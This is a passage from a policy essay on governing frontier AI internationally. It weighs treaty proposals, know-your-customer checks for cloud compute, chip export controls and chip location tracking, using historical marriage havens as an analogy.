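Governments already accept having foreigners grade their aviation regulators, though they may resent it for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the international standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. No treaty obliges a country to pass, but its airlines want access to US airports.

A government could also use an import ban for protectionism, by calling a competitor's AI unsafe to keep it out. World trade law allows restrictions that protect life or health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily, and it has a separate exception for national security. A ban based on international standards would be easier to defend than one based on a single government's judgement. The law is less clear on restrictions that depend on how a product was made, as this ban would. It could block one of two identical programs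 because of where the model that wrote it was trained.

Customs officers would also struggle to tell the two programs apart. Timber certifiers have the same problem and handle it with records that track the wood from forest to shop. Similar records could work for large software companies, which have auditors and a reputation to lose, but would be much less effective against a small supplier willing to lie.

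The hardest problem is probably rivalry between the great powers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states don't have the common interest in AI that they had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If China stayed out and offered its own chips and market to uncertified countries, Norvia could join China's bloc and lose much less. The proposal also excludes AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could protect a dangerous project by taking it over.

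The precedents are encouraging but weaker than they look. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the aviation body was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this improvement. The share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals still launder.

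### Treaty proposals since 2023

No government has set up an International AI Organization. The idea has mainly influenced other proposals, including *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites it and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Under the treaty, training above a compute threshold would need close oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the training if the risks were unacceptable.

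The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a much harsher draft in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and tracked chips. If any country tried to build superhuman AI, including one that had never joined, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

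None of the methods used against marriage havens involved the threat of force. Such a threat would be absurd against a village that sold weddings, and whether it is reasonable against a data centre depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks it is that the model inside could cause a catastrophe. It could also start a war if a government misjudged what a foreign laboratory was doing. The institute itself has said that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

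### Making cloud companies check their customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. A provider would have to identify any customer above a compute threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It would also have to refuse customers the government had barred.

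The provider already has most of the information it needs, because it bills by the chip-hour and chip-hours convert easily into operations. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, add that providers could probably tell a large training run from other work without reading the customer's code or data. Without such access, providers could not currently tell what data the customer was using or whether the customer had run a required safety test.

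Egan and Heim prefer this to a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers. They make the same argument about American influence as other defenders of renting, and they also expect that American providers would lose business under a ban.

The US Commerce Department proposed a version of the scheme on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers, and the department could have restricted certain people or countries. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty to report would have applied even if a provider knew only that such training was highly probable.

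The proposal rested on two executive orders, one from the end of President Trump's first term and one from President Biden. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the source of the reporting duty for AI. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The export rule of November 2026 revives part of the proposal, because a data centre in Jakarta needs to know who owns its customers to tell whether it needs a licence.

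The industry complained mainly about the burden. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked that providers be able to rely on customers' own statements about their models. This would cost little, but it would repeat the arrangement at the Gretna smithy, where the attendant took couples' word that they had lived in Scotland for 21 days. Checking customers' statements against billing data would be a reasonable compromise, since a customer can lie more easily about its purpose than about the number of chips it has paid for.

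Governments tried to use intermediaries against marriage havens too. The Manx law of 1757 made clergymen liable to punishment, and the failed bill of 1855 would have punished the publicans and toll-keepers who married English couples. The Manx legislature could punish the clergymen because it governed the island. An American rule for American cloud companies reaches further because those companies own data centres in many countries, but it does not cover a Norvian company with Norvian owners.

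For that reason, Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. Otherwise, customers will move their work to providers that check them less closely. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and puts oversight of compute providers among those with the strongest case for international rules.

### If training becomes cheaper

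Any scheme with a compute threshold will weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and 760 H100s could then train it in about a year. A developer could also split a training run among several providers so that none of them handled enough of it to have to report it.

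Egan and Heim answer that the government should review the threshold regularly and that providers should share information to catch customers who split their work. Both would help, but lowering the threshold each year would subject more universities and ordinary businesses to the checks, until the checks became expensive and unpopular. A high threshold would still cover the newest models, because leading developers will probably use all the computing power they can get. But it would miss an older capability that now needs much less computing power, which would still be dangerous if it helped someone make a biological weapon. Thresholds can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps by several years, but they can't prevent it indefinitely.

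### Controlling the supply of chips

Controlling the supply of chips at the source is the one proposal with no real counterpart in the marriage case. Training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can design or make. A Scottish wedding required only the couple's consent, so England had nothing it could withhold to prevent one. Like the November rule on rented chips, control at the source acts on C in the decision rule.

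Existing American chip export controls do not depend on whether a buyer follows safety rules, so a country with weak rules and good relations with Washington can still buy chips. Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, to sell the best American chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards for AI. This would redirect the controls from a rival to havens.

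The American government has so far shown little interest in imposing worldwide conditions. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for exports of advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

### Checking where a chip is

A supplier that sets conditions needs to know where its chips end up. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of the data centre, statements by the company, and signals from the chip.

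The third could work by timing a chip's replies. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the server. A chip in Johor could pass. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner could make a chip appear further away by delaying its reply, but could not make it appear nearer, because the signal cannot travel faster.

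The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. That would make it hard for the industry to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible.

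The bill's prospects improved in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package. According to Faisal, his was the last approval needed to attach three of them:

- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
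- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

None of the three is law yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but not every measure in the draft becomes law. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip measure removed from the bill.

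Location checks would help against smuggling, but they show only where a chip is, not who is using it. The Blackwell chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would have passed every location check. A government that wants to know who is renting chips has to combine location checks with identity checks by the data centre.

### Depending on one supplier country

Other countries have good reason to dislike a system that depends on the United States. An American president could use chip controls to win a trade dispute, or stop enforcing them, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. A tracking system could also give the US government detailed information about an ally's computing power, and buyers might worry that a chip that reports its location could be switched off from abroad. Other countries will spend more on replacing American chips the more often the United States uses its control over them.

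Supporters can reply that replacing them is slow. The supply chain also runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States needs some cooperation from its allies, and the MATCH Act's 150 days are an attempt to get it. Certification could make the arrangement fairer, because an international body would decide which countries qualified for chips, but the United States would have to give up some of its discretion and has shown no sign of wanting to. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds the benefits of international rules lower or mixed for chip distribution, unlike for cloud companies.

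### After someone copies the weights

All three proposals are better at stopping a haven from training a model than at controlling a model that already exists. Customs officers can't search every internet connection for copied weights. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a group that wanted to use a stolen or published model in one attack might need only a few servers, well below any threshold for identity checks.

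Trager and colleagues would license data centres only if they protect frontier models against theft. This would not stop a developer from publishing the weights on purpose, unless the licence also controlled publication. The need for chips would still limit how widely anyone could offer a copied model, because serving millions of customers takes large data centres that governments can find. The proposals would therefore work much better against a company doing business from a haven than against a small group using a copied model to cause harm.
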